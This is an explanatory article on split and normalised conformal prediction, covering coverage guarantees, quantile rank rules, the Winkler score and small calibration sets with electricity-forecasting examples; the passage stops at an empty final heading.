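# Split and normalised conformal prediction: turning point forecasts into prediction intervals when error variance changes

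## Point forecasts, errors and prediction intervals

Split conformal prediction puts a range with a stated reliability around a forecast from any model. It takes the model's errors on past cases that were not used to train it, finds a high quantile of them (for a 90% range, roughly the value that nine errors in ten do not exceed), and uses that value as the half-width of the range around the next forecast. Normalised conformal prediction adapts this method to quantities that are harder to predict at some times than at others. It divides each error by its predicted size, so that the range is wider on volatile days and narrower on calm ones. Researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed both methods in the early 2000s, and forecasters have since applied them to electricity prices, among other things.

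### What a point forecast leaves out

Suppose a grid operator's model predicts that electricity demand will peak at 40 gigawatts (GW) tomorrow. This single predicted value is a point forecast. The operator must decide tonight how many power stations to keep on standby, which depends on how high the peak could plausibly be. A peak that could reach 46 GW requires far more reserve than one that could reach only 41 GW, but the point forecast is the same in both cases. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) point out in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* that most traditional regression methods return only one summary of the possible outcomes, usually the mean, and nothing about the spread.

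A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future value with a stated probability, for example "37 to 43 GW, with probability 90%". Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, prefers this term to "confidence interval", which statisticians usually reserve for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true average January peak, whereas tomorrow's peak is still random.

The 90% describes how the procedure performs over many days, so if the operator issues such an interval every evening, about nine in ten should contain the peak. The share of values allowed to fall outside is the miss rate, α (alpha), which is 0.1 here. If misses are independent from day to day, the chance of at least one in a week is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Containing all seven peaks with 90% probability requires wider intervals.

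### Coverage and changing variance

The probability that the interval contains the future value, averaged over all conditions, is its marginal coverage. If Y is the outcome, X the information available beforehand (the weekday, the temperature forecast) and C(X) the interval, the requirement is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

An interval can reach 90% coverage on average and still miss often when demand is hard to predict. Suppose the operator's errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 GW on four days in five, and of 3 GW on the fifth, when a cold snap or a storm makes demand volatile. An interval of constant width then needs to be about ±2.4 GW to reach 90% overall. It contains the peak on about 98% of the calm days and about 57% of the volatile ones, which meets the marginal requirement because 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 57% is about 90%. But it misses the peak on nearly half of the volatile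 days, when the operator most needs it. In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017) distinguish marginal coverage from conditional coverage, which is the probability that the interval contains the outcome under a given condition and is a much stronger property.

Errors whose variance changes with conditions or over time, like the operator's, are heteroscedastic. The normalised version of the method is meant for such errors.

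Observations are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, because dealing an ace first makes a second ace less likely. Exchangeability is therefore a weaker condition than the usual assumption of independent draws from one distribution, as Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020) explain in *Conformal Prediction*. The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction relies on this condition. Daily electricity demand in calendar order does not meet it, since high demand on a Tuesday raises the chance of high demand the next day more than it raises the chance of high demand three months later.

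### Width and the Winkler score

Coverage alone does not make an interval useful, since an interval from 0 to 1,000 GW always contains the true value. Dewolf and colleagues therefore also judge intervals by their average width, where width is the distance between the two ends (6 GW for the interval from 37 to 43 GW). Two methods are hard to compare, though, when one has slightly higher coverage and the other has slightly narrower intervals.

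The statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972 a score that puts both on one scale. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, the Winkler score S is

- u − l, if y lies inside the interval;
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y), if y falls below it;
- (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u), if y falls above it.

Lower scores are better. With α = 0.1, the penalty factor is 20. If tomorrow's peak is 41.5 GW, the interval from 37 to 43 GW contains it and scores its width, 6. If the peak is 44 GW, the interval misses by 1 GW and scores 6 + 20 × 1 = 26.

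The factor 2/α makes the average score lowest when intervals miss at the intended rate. Widening the interval by 0.1 GW at each end adds 0.2 to the width every day and cuts the penalty by 2 on each day with a miss, so the two effects balance when one day in ten is a miss. If misses are more frequent than that, widening the intervals lowers the average score, and if they are less frequent, narrowing them does. The same arithmetic applied to each end separately puts the balance at 5% of outcomes above the interval and 5% below, which matters when errors are lopsided.

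### Two older routes, and why they come out too narrow

Long before conformal prediction, forecasters built most intervals from a normal distribution. They added and subtracted a multiple of the forecast error's standard deviation from the point forecast, using 1.645 for a 90% interval and 1.96 for a 95% interval. With a standard deviation of 1.8 GW, the operator's 90% interval is 40 ± 1.645 × 1.8, or about 37 to 43 GW.

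Real forecast errors are often not normal. Occasional outliers give them heavy tails, and Chatfield notes that economic quantities with steady percentage growth tend to produce errors skewed to the right. Heavy tails reduce coverage mainly in intervals with very high confidence levels. For example, if the errors follow a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the forecaster knows their variance exactly, the normal formula covers about 91% of outcomes when the target is 90%, and about 98% when the target is 99%.

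At 90% the bigger problem is usually the standard deviation. The textbook formulas for it treat the model as true and known. In practice the analyst has searched for a well-fitting model on the same data, its parameters are only estimates, and the process behind the data may change, as it did for many economic series in the 1973 oil crisis. Chatfield describes how the statistician David Draper assessed ten econometric models for predicting the price of oil from data up to 1980. Their intervals for the 1990 price often differed widely, and none contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the overall predictive variance came from uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, which is normally the only part an analyst counts.

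The shortfall also occurs outside oil. In *Prediction intervals too narrow*, on R-bloggers, the forecasting researcher Rob Hyndman recalls measuring it in 2002 for a family of exponential smoothing models, which forecast from weighted averages of past values. Their nominal 95% intervals contained only 71% to 87% of the values in data not used to fit the models.

The other traditional method does not assume that errors are normally distributed. It bases the interval's width on the spread of the model's in-sample errors, which are the gaps between past observations and the model's fitted values. For instance, the forecaster might use the 90th percentile of their absolute values. This gets the shape of the error distribution roughly right, but the intervals are still too narrow because fitting the model makes these errors small.

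In linear regression, in-sample errors are smaller on average than errors on new outcomes. With n observations, p fitted coefficients and noise of variance σ², the expected mean squared error is σ²(1 − p/n) in sample and σ²(1 + p/n) for new outcomes at the same inputs. With 100 observations and 20 coefficients, these are 0.8σ² and 1.2σ², and if the noise is normal, a 90% interval based on the in-sample errors covers about 82% of new outcomes. With as many coefficients as observations, the in-sample errors are all zero and the interval has zero width. Lei and colleagues warn that intervals from fitted errors "can grossly undercover".

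Flexible models are worse in this respect. Chatfield cites neural networks that he and Julian Faraway fitted to a well-known series of airline data. The standard deviation of the errors was typically about twice as large on the test data as on the training data, and the ratio was larger for the more complicated networks, which fitted the training data better. If errors are normal and their true standard deviation is twice the one used to compute the interval, a nominal 90% interval covers only about 59% of outcomes.

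The remedy is to use held-out errors, which are forecast errors on observations not used to fit the model. Williams and Goodman tried this in 1971 on monthly counts of business telephone lines. As Chatfield describes it, they fitted their model to the first part of the series, forecast the second part, moved one observation from the second part to the first, refitted the model and repeated the process. The errors resembled a gamma distribution, which is skewed, more than a normal one, so they took the interval limits directly from the observed errors. The results were promising, but the method was little used, presumably because it needed more computing power than was available in the early 1970s. Chatfield thought it was due for reassessment, though he considered the properties of such empirical methods not yet fully established.

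### From digit recognition to electricity prices

A guarantee for intervals built on held-out errors came indirectly from machine learning, starting with a paper on classification, *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998). *Learning by Transduction* followed an algorithm from an earlier lecture, *Machine Learning* (1996, online since 2025), which defines transduction as going from particular past examples to particular future ones without first deriving a general rule.

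Gammerman and colleagues tested their algorithm on telling a handwritten 2 from a handwritten 7. The algorithm gives the new image each label in turn and each time fits a support-vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on a subset of the examples, called support vectors. A good fit has few support vectors. If all examples come from the same source, the new image is no more likely than any other to be one of them. So if only 5% of the examples are support vectors and the new image is among them when labelled "7", that is evidence against "7" at the 5% level. On 100 test digits, the new algorithm made five errors and an ordinary support-vector machine made one, so they kept the ordinary machine's predictions and attached their own confidence values to them.

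Full conformal prediction takes much more computation for numerical outcomes, because there is a continuum of possible values instead of two candidate labels, and the method in principle refits the model for each value, for every new case. Shortcuts exist only for some models. *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, 2002) avoids the repeated refitting by fitting the model once, on one part of the data, and ranking its errors on the rest, the calibration set. This method is split conformal prediction, which the machine-learning literature usually calls inductive conformal prediction.

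Splitting the data leaves the model fewer examples to learn from, which can widen the intervals. On a standard data set of Boston house values, the median 90% interval was 9.5 thousand dollars wide with a split, against 7.5 thousand for the better of two versions without one. At 99%, the split gave the narrower interval, 15.6 thousand against 18.8 thousand. The researchers judged the loss small compared with the saving in computation, which seems fair for large data sets, where working without a split may not be feasible.

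The same 2002 paper already contains a normalised score, which divides each error by a second regression's prediction of its size. Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman later developed the idea further for nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts from the most similar past cases. They used two normalised scores in 2008 and extended the set to six in 2011, in *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours*, which cites the 2002 paper as a precedent.

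Statisticians came to the split method late. In a 2018 journal article, Lei and colleagues remarked that it seemed to have been overlooked, credited the 2002 paper among others, and released software for it. They also included a normalised version, in which the interval width varies locally. Kath and Ziel's *Conformal Prediction Interval Estimations* (2019, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2021) then applied the method to electricity prices, using data from the Nordic day-ahead market, the German intraday market and a 2014 forecasting competition.

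Kath and Ziel list the time ordering of prices among the drawbacks of conformal prediction. If the market moves from one regime (a period when the error distribution is roughly stable) to another, exchangeability fails, and past errors may be a poor guide to the next one. They advise against the method for series with strong structural breaks.

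## Building a symmetric interval from held-out errors

Take a trader who has a model that predicts tomorrow's noon electricity price and who wants a 90% interval around its forecast. Split conformal prediction builds the interval in five steps, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) set out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*:

1. Split the past observations into two parts. One part is for fitting the model, and the other, with n observations, is the calibration set.
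2. Fit the point forecast on the first part only.
3. Predict every observation in the calibration set with the fitted model, and record the absolute error |y − ŷ|, where y is the outcome and ŷ the forecast. This number is the observation's score.
4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the threshold, q.
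5. For a new case, compute the forecast ŷ with the same model. The interval runs from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

Lei and colleagues divide the data at random into equal halves, whereas Kath and Ziel keep 75% for fitting. *Distribution-Free Inference for LightGBM and GLM with Tweedie Loss* (Manna, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study of insurance claims, repeats Lei and colleagues' advice that fitting a complex model may need the larger share of the data.

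Suppose the trader's calibration set has 19 days, with these absolute errors in euros per megawatt-hour:

1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16, 20, 30.

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and the rank is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. The 18th smallest error is 20 euros, so this is the threshold, and every interval extends 20 euros either side of the forecast. A forecast of 85 euros becomes an interval from 65 to 105, and a forecast of 40 becomes one from 20 to 60.

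The same errors serve for any other target, because α enters only at step 4:

| Target coverage | (n + 1)(1 − α) | Rank | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 80% | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| 90% | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| 95% | 19 | 19 | 30 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 20 | none |

The threshold is always one of the observed errors, so it changes in jumps when the calibration set is small. The last row has no threshold because there is no 20th error.

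None of the steps depends on how the model works, so the model can be a regression, a neural network or an expert's guess, provided that the calibration observations were not used to form it. A poor model makes large errors, so its intervals are wide.

Step 5 is equivalent to including every price y whose score |y − ŷ| is at most q. Angelopoulos and colleagues define the general method this way, for any score that grows as the outcome fits the forecast less well. This form makes the method easier to extend, because a different score changes the shape of the interval but not the sorting and ranking steps.

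Refitting the model on all the data after computing the threshold should improve its forecasts, but the threshold then describes the errors of a different model from the one at the centre of the interval. The jackknife has the same kind of mismatch. It fits n models that each leave out one observation, collects the error on the observation left out, and centres the interval on another model fitted to all the data. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for a contrived algorithm that predicts worse with n observations than with n − 1, this interval never contains the outcome. The jackknife usually comes close to its target coverage with well-behaved models, so the mismatch is mainly a problem for unstable ones, such as least-squares regression with nearly as many coefficients as observations.

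Kath and Ziel's rule of thumb for the cost of splitting is that the method needs 25% to 50% more observations than its alternatives.

### Why the errors must be held out

The threshold can bound the next error only if the calibration errors resemble it, and in-sample errors are usually too small. An extreme case is a model that predicts tomorrow's price by copying the price of the most similar past day. For a day in its fitting data, the most similar day is that day itself, so every in-sample error is zero, the threshold is zero, and the interval is a single price. On new days the model could easily be wrong by 20 euros.

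More data does not always remove the problem. Barber and colleagues use an artificial construction to prove that, for any sample size of two or more, there is a data distribution and a regression algorithm for which the interval built from in-sample errors has zero coverage.

In practice, the in-sample interval's shortfall depends on the model, and may be very small for simple models. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, compared the two kinds of error on 14,407 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, each 27 years long. Their point forecasts came from three standard models with few parameters: exponential smoothing, the Theta method (exponential smoothing plus a trend) and ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own past values and errors. They turned these forecasts into predictive distributions by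 four methods, including conformal prediction, and calibrated each method once on in-sample errors and once on held-out errors.

In-sample errors did better than held-out errors in 11 of the 12 combinations. For exponential smoothing, conformal prediction with in-sample errors improved on the model's own normal-distribution forecasts by 3.1%, compared with 1.8% with held-out errors. For the other two models, the gap was at most 0.3 percentage points. Held-out calibration also took roughly 200 times as long to compute, because it required refitting each model for every past month.

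This is a narrow exception to the rule. If the formulas for linear regression are any guide, a model with five coefficients and 312 observations has in-sample errors only about 1.6% smaller than its errors on new data. Zaborowski and colleagues also rescaled the in-sample errors by each model's own estimate of its forecast uncertainty, which corrects for the number of parameters, and their held-out sets had 72 fewer errors. They graded whole predictive distributions with a single accuracy score and did not check whether 90% intervals contained 90% of outcomes. Their results do not support using the raw in-sample errors of a neural network.

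### Why the rank uses n + 1

The 90% target applies to the next error, which is not among the 19 calibration errors. Including it makes 20 errors, and if they are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The chance that it does not exceed the 18th smallest calibration error is therefore 18 in 20, or 90%.

Using n instead of n + 1 to compute the rank can make the interval too narrow. With 10 calibration errors, n × 0.9 gives rank 9, and the chance that a new error is no larger than the 9th smallest is only 9 in 11, or 82%. The correct rank is ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, which gives 10 in 11, or 91%. With 19 errors, the two calculations give the same rank, since ⌈19 × 0.9⌉ and ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ are both 18.

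Standard software can introduce a similar error without warning, because the usual quantile function interpolates between neighbouring values. Under the common definition that Zaborowski and colleagues use, the 90% quantile of the 19 errors is 16.8, a fifth of the way from the 17th (16) to the 18th (20). An interval of ±16.8 has coverage between 85% and 90%.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) corrects for this by taking the quantile at level ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/n, here 18/19, and using the higher neighbour instead of interpolating. With these 19 errors, the paper's Python code overshoots because NumPy measures quantile levels along the 18 gaps between the sorted errors. The level 18/19 falls just past the 18th error, so the code returns the 19th, which is 30. The resulting interval is valid but 50%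 wider than necessary. Sorting the errors and picking the 18th directly avoids both problems.

These differences shrink quickly as the calibration set grows. For example, Uniejewski and Ziel (2025), in *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction*, take the 90% quantile of 364 absolute errors without the correction, which gives rank 328 instead of 329.

Kath and Ziel write the rule as a count. For a candidate threshold λ they compute

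r(λ) = (number of calibration errors smaller than λ, plus 1) / (n + 1),

and choose the smallest calibration error λ for which r(λ) ≥ 1 − α. In the example, 16 errors are smaller than 16, so r(16) = 17/20 = 0.85, which is too low. Seventeen errors are smaller than 20, so r(20) = 18/20 = 0.90, and the threshold is 20, as before.

The two rules agree whenever all errors differ. The k-th smallest error then has k − 1 errors below it, so r equals k/(n + 1). Therefore r is at least 1 − α exactly when k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), and the smallest such whole number is the rank from step 4. Kath and Ziel's toy example has three errors, the largest of which is 4, and α = 0.3. Their rule selects the 4, and so does the rank rule, since ⌈(3 + 1) × 0.7⌉ = 3.

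The rank rule and the counting formula can give different results when errors are tied. If the 17th error in the example were 20 instead of 16, the rank rule would still give 20. Only 16 errors would then be strictly smaller than 20, so the counting formula would give 0.85 for 20, which is too low, and the next candidate would be 30. The counting formula can therefore make the interval wider than necessary, but never narrower. Ties at the critical rank should be rare when prices are recorded in cents.

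### The smallest usable calibration set

With eight errors, the rank for a 90% interval is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth error. A new error has a 1/9 chance, about 11%, of being larger than all eight, so an interval whose half-width is the largest of them would miss more often than the 10% allowed. Lei and colleagues and Barber and colleagues set the threshold to infinity in this case. The interval then meets the 90% guarantee but is useless because it covers every possible price.

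The interval is finite only if n ≥ 1/α − 1. That means at least 9 errors for a 90% interval, 19 for 95%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. With 18 errors, the rank for a 95% interval is ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈18.05⌉ = 19, one more than the number of errors available, so the interval is infinite.

With the minimum number of calibration errors, the threshold is the largest error, so a single bad day sets the width of every interval. If the trader's worst error had been 90 euros instead of 30, the 95% interval would have grown from ±30 to ±90, while the 90% interval would have stayed at ±20. Kath and Ziel warn that outliers have a large effect when the history is short, and they advise forecasters to inspect the series before fitting anything. Even with a year of daily data, a 99% interval depends on very few days. With 364 errors, the rank is 362, so the threshold is the third-largest error.

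### Historical simulation

Studies of electricity markets often compare conformal prediction with historical simulation, which uses the signed errors y − ŷ instead of their absolute values. It adds a low and a high quantile of these errors to the forecast, normally the 5% and 95% quantiles for a 90% interval. The name comes from finance in the early 1990s, where banks used the method to estimate Value-at-Risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a given small probability. Williams and Goodman had already used the method for telephone forecasts in 1971, and Zaborowski and colleagues note that the 1971 paper also discussed absolute errors.

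Suppose the trader's 19 errors had these signs, with the largest misses coming from price spikes above the forecast:

−14, −10, −8, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 16, 20, 30.

With the interpolating definition, the 5% quantile of the errors is −10.4 and the 95% quantile is 21. A forecast of 85 euros then has an interval from 74.6 to 106 euros, which is 31.4 wide. Split conformal prediction gives 65 to 105. The interval extends further above the forecast than below it, just as the errors extend further above zero than below it.

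However, part of the reduction in width comes from lower coverage. The 17 errors from −10 to 20 have 16 gaps between them, and a new error falls into one of those gaps with probability 16/20. The interval also covers part of the gap at each end, so its coverage is between 80% and 90%. Plain quantiles lose more coverage here than in the conformal case because the shortfall occurs at both ends.

Historical simulation has a clearer advantage when the model is biased. If a model's forecasts are always 13 to 17 euros too low, historical simulation uses the signed errors to shift the interval up to where the prices are, and the interval is at most 4 euros wide. The conformal interval stays centred on the forecast and extends 13 to 17 euros on each side, although no price ever falls in its lower half.

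The methods also differ in how a forecaster can interpret the ends of the interval. Uniejewski and Ziel turn point forecasts of German electricity demand, wind and solar output into quantiles. In their conformal version, the 5th and 95th percentiles are the forecast minus and plus the 90% quantile of the absolute errors, which assumes that errors are symmetric. Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025) point out in *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* that a conformal interval is valid for any error distribution, but that the way misses are split between the two sides is arbitrary. For example, three of the 19 errors (16, 20 and 30) fall outside the trader's 80% interval of ±14, all of them above it.

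On average, the choice between historical simulation and conformal prediction may matter little. In Zaborowski and colleagues' comparison on monthly series, using held-out errors, historical simulation improved on the benchmark by 2.6% for the Theta method and conformal prediction by 2.3%. For ARIMA, the improvements were 3.2% and 3.4% respectively. For exponential smoothing, both improved on it by 1.8%.

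### One width for every forecast

The calibration errors fix the threshold before the new case arrives. Tomorrow's wind forecast, the day of the week and yesterday's prices affect the centre of the interval through the point forecast, but not its width. Historical simulation has the same limitation because its two offsets are also constants.

The trader's intervals, like the grid operator's, are therefore too wide on calm days and too narrow on volatile ones. A more accurate model would narrow them, but by the same amount every day.

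Solar output shows the problem clearly because it is certain to be zero at night. An interval of constant width would be as wide at midnight as at noon, and would often extend below zero. Uniejewski and Ziel handle this manually by building no interval when the solar forecast is zero and cutting off negative values elsewhere.

They also calibrate each hour of the day separately, as Lipiecki and Uniejewski do for German electricity prices. The width can then differ between 3 a.m. and 6 p.m., but at 6 p.m. it is the same on a quiet Sunday as on a weekday with little wind. Grouping the days by wind or season as well would help only if each group kept enough errors. Splitting a year of data into ten groups leaves about 36 errors per group for each hour, which is enough for a 95% interval but too few for a 99% one.

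## The coverage guarantee and its proof

The trader's interval comes with a guarantee that holds for any forecasting model and any number of calibration errors. Let S₁ to Sₙ be the calibration scores, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new case, which the trader can compute only once the price is out. The threshold q is the calibration score at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, then

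P(Y ∈ C(X)) = P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

If the scores also cannot tie, coverage is less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). A 90% interval then has coverage between 90% and 95% with 19 calibration errors, and between 90% and 90.1% with 999. The researchers at Royal Holloway proved the lower bound, and Lei and colleagues later proved the upper bound.

### The proof

The argument uses nothing but the order of the scores. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives a short version, which runs as follows.

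1. By construction, the interval contains the outcome exactly when the new score is at most q.
2. Sort all n + 1 scores together, breaking any ties at random, and let R be the rank of the new score. For any rank r, exactly one of the n + 1 scores has that rank, so their chances of having it add up to 1. Exchangeability makes these chances equal, because swapping the new case with a calibration case leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Each chance is therefore 1/(n + 1), and P(R ≤ k) = k/(n + 1).
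3. If the new score is larger than q, at least k calibration scores are smaller than it, so R is at least k + 1. Therefore, whenever R is at most k, the new score is at most q and the interval contains the outcome.
4. Coverage is therefore at least k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this is at least 1 − α.

If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and the interval always contains the outcome.

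For the upper bound, suppose no two scores are equal. If the new score is below q, at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller than it, so R is at most k. The implication in step 3 then holds in both directions, and coverage is exactly k/(n + 1). Rounding up makes k less than 1 larger, so it raises coverage by less than 1/(n + 1).

Step 3 is needed because the trader computes q from n scores, while the ranks are among n + 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this step separately as a "replacement lemma": the new score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it is at most the k-th smallest of all n + 1 scores. The guarantee can therefore cover the new outcome even though q is computed without it.

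Adding one observation to a small calibration set can change coverage noticeably. With 18 errors, the threshold for a 90% interval is the largest error, and coverage is 18/19, or 94.7%. With 19 errors, the threshold is the second largest, and coverage is exactly 90%.

Ties can only raise coverage. If all errors are equal, the threshold equals the new error and the interval always contains the new value. The main upper bound in Angelopoulos and colleagues' book accounts for ties by adding the probability that the new score equals any other score, which can make the bound far too loose. A solar forecast that is exactly right every night has an error of zero about half the time, so the extra term is about 50 percentage points and the bound is useless. An exercise in the book gives a second bound, which adds only the expected share of scores equal to the threshold. In the solar example, the threshold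 for a 90% interval lies among the daytime errors, so if these all differ, coverage is at most 1/(n + 1) above the target.

Zeni and colleagues describe a "smoothed" version of conformal prediction that uses a random number to settle ties and has coverage of exactly 1 − α. Its drawback is that borderline values are included in the interval or left out by chance.

### Why a poor forecast costs width and not coverage

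The proof does not involve the shape of the error distribution, so errors can be skewed or heavy-tailed. The interval is the same whether the trader ranks the absolute errors or their squares, because the 18th smallest squared error is the square of the 18th smallest absolute error.

The forecast does not have to be accurate either. Suppose a coding mistake makes every forecast 50 euros too low, on the calibration days as well as on new ones. The trader's 19 signed errors, which ran from −14 to 30, now run from 36 to 80. The 18th smallest is 70, so the interval extends 70 euros either side of the forecast instead of 20, but its coverage is still 90%.

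Correct coverage is therefore not evidence that a model is good. The upper bound does keep the intervals from being much wider than the model's errors require. If the errors are independent draws from one distribution, then under mild conditions the threshold approaches the true 90th percentile of the absolute errors as the calibration set grows.

The guarantee would fail if the mistake affected only the new forecasts, for example because a software update introduced it after calibration. The new error would then come from a different process, and it would probably be larger than all 19 calibration errors.

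### The score must be fixed before calibration

The theorem assumes that the scores are exchangeable. This holds if the days are exchangeable and the same fixed function turns each day into a score. Before seeing the calibration errors, the trader must therefore choose everything that goes into this function, including the model, its settings, the type of score and, in normalised conformal prediction, the scale function.

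According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, it is enough for the guarantee that the calibration days and the new day are exchangeable given the data used to fit the model. This holds if the fitting data are independent of the rest, even if they come from another source. The trader could fit the model to French prices and calibrate it on German ones, and the guarantee would still hold, though the intervals might be wide.

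The rule is easy to break without noticing. Suppose the trader calibrates two equally good models, whose errors are unrelated, on the same 19 days and then uses the one with the smaller threshold. Each model's interval has 90% coverage, but the chosen one has only about 86%, because a small threshold is partly luck. With ten such models, coverage falls to about 78%. The loss is smaller when the models make similar errors, as they usually do in practice, or when the calibration set is large. With two models and 999 calibration errors, coverage is about 89.5%. In a similar exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the user picks the model with the lower squared error on the calibration set.

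Removing outliers has a similar effect. If the trader always deletes the two largest of the 19 calibration errors as exceptional, the rank rule picks the largest of the remaining 17. The formula then gives a coverage of 17/18, or 94%. But this error is the 17th smallest of the original 19, so the true coverage is 17/20, or 85%.

The safe procedure is to compare models and tune settings on the fitting data only, or on a separate third subset, and to use the calibration set once.

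### What the probability averages over

The 90% in the theorem is an average over both the new case and the draw of the calibration set. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023) point out in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* that, in practice, users reuse one calibration set for many new cases. That set may happen to contain unusually small errors.

The share of future outcomes that intervals from one particular calibration set would contain is its realised coverage. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, describe how it varies when errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Let F(x) be the share of all errors that are at most x. The realised coverage is then F(q). Applying F to an error turns it into a number that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the error distribution.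 F also preserves the order of the errors, so F(q) is the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers. Its distribution is known to be Beta(k, n + 1 − k), which has

mean = k/(n + 1) and variance = k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

The mean is the coverage from the theorem. The spread around it depends only on n and k, so the same figures apply to electricity prices and house values. For 90% intervals they are:

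| Calibration errors | Rank | Standard deviation of realised coverage | Chance that it is below 90% | Chance that it is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 0.065 | 42% | 20% |
| 36 | 34 | 0.044 | 29% | 8% |
| 99 | 90 | 0.030 | 46% | 6% |
| 364 | 329 | 0.016 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 999 | 900 | 0.009 | 49% | under 0.01% |

As the calibration set grows, the typical shortfall below 90% gets smaller, but the chance of a shortfall does not, because the distribution stays centred near 90%. The figure for 36 errors is lower than the others mainly because the rank rounds up a long way, which raises average coverage to 91.9%.

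Small calibration sets are common even when data are plentiful. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, consider aircraft designers, who need separate error estimates for each region of an aircraft and may have few simulations for some regions. The trader has the same problem with groups of about 36 errors.

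Misses on different days are also linked because the intervals share a calibration set. If the threshold is too low by chance, misses are more frequent on all of those days, and if it is too high, they are less frequent. With 19 calibration errors, the chance that the next two intervals both contain the price is (18 × 19)/(20 × 21), or 81.4%, compared with 81% if misses were independent. The chance that all seven intervals in a week contain the price is 53% instead of 48%, so a week with at least one miss is slightly less likely than it would be with independent misses.

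The spread also matters for backtests. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the coverage measured on a finite test set follows a Beta-binomial distribution, which reflects random variation in both the calibration and test sets. If a trader calibrates once on 99 errors and tests on 100 independent days, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, so a result of 86% would be unremarkable.

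### Getting at least 90% from the calibration set in hand

A user cannot be certain of getting 90% coverage from one particular calibration set, but can limit the chance of a shortfall to a chosen level δ (delta) by using a higher rank. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives this correction.

The rank follows from a count. Realised coverage is below 90% when the threshold lies below the true 90th percentile of the absolute errors. This happens when at most n − k calibration errors exceed that percentile. If the errors are independent, each one exceeds it with probability 0.1, so the number that do is binomial. In general, the user picks the smallest rank k for which

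P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ n − k) ≤ δ.

With 99 errors, about ten should lie beyond the true 90th percentile. If the threshold has the usual rank of 90, coverage falls below 90% when nine or fewer do, which has a probability of 46%. Rank 93 lowers the limit to six errors and the probability to 12%, which is still above δ = 0.1. Rank 94 lowers them to five errors and 6%, so the threshold is the sixth-largest error instead of the tenth-largest.

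| Calibration errors | Usual rank | Rank for 90% confidence | Average coverage at the higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 34 | 36 | 97.3% |
| 99 | 90 | 94 | 94.0% |
| 364 | 329 | 336 | 92.1% |
| 999 | 900 | 912 | 91.2% |

If errors are normal, the correction makes the interval about 14% wider with 99 calibration errors and about 4% wider with 999. The correction is impossible with 19 errors, because even an interval based on the largest error has a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) of having less than 90% coverage. The trader would need at least 22 errors.

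Vovk also gives a simpler formula that avoids binomial probabilities. It replaces the miss rate α in the ordinary method with α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 999 errors, this lowers the miss rate from 10% to 6.6% and gives rank 934, which is much more cautious than the binomial rank of 912. With 115 errors or fewer, the adjusted miss rate is negative, so the formula can't be used. Software computes binomial probabilities instantly, so there is little reason to use the simpler formula.

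Both results are closely related to tolerance regions, a statistical method from the 1940s for constructing ranges that contain a given share of a population with a given confidence. More recent work has made the correction easier to apply. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues released software for a guarantee of this kind that works alongside common conformal prediction libraries. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) presents a rule for choosing the rank, called the Small-Sample Beta Correction. A variant of the rule is for coverage over a future window of a given length. It may suit the trader better, since the number of misses next quarter matters more in practice than the long-run rate.

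This kind of guarantee is an advantage of splitting the data. Full conformal prediction satisfies the same average guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, with probability close to α, the data produce intervals that miss every future outcome. The score is artificial, and scores used in practice may behave well. But split conformal prediction needs only independent data to rule out such cases, while full conformal prediction needs further assumptions.

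### What fails without exchangeability

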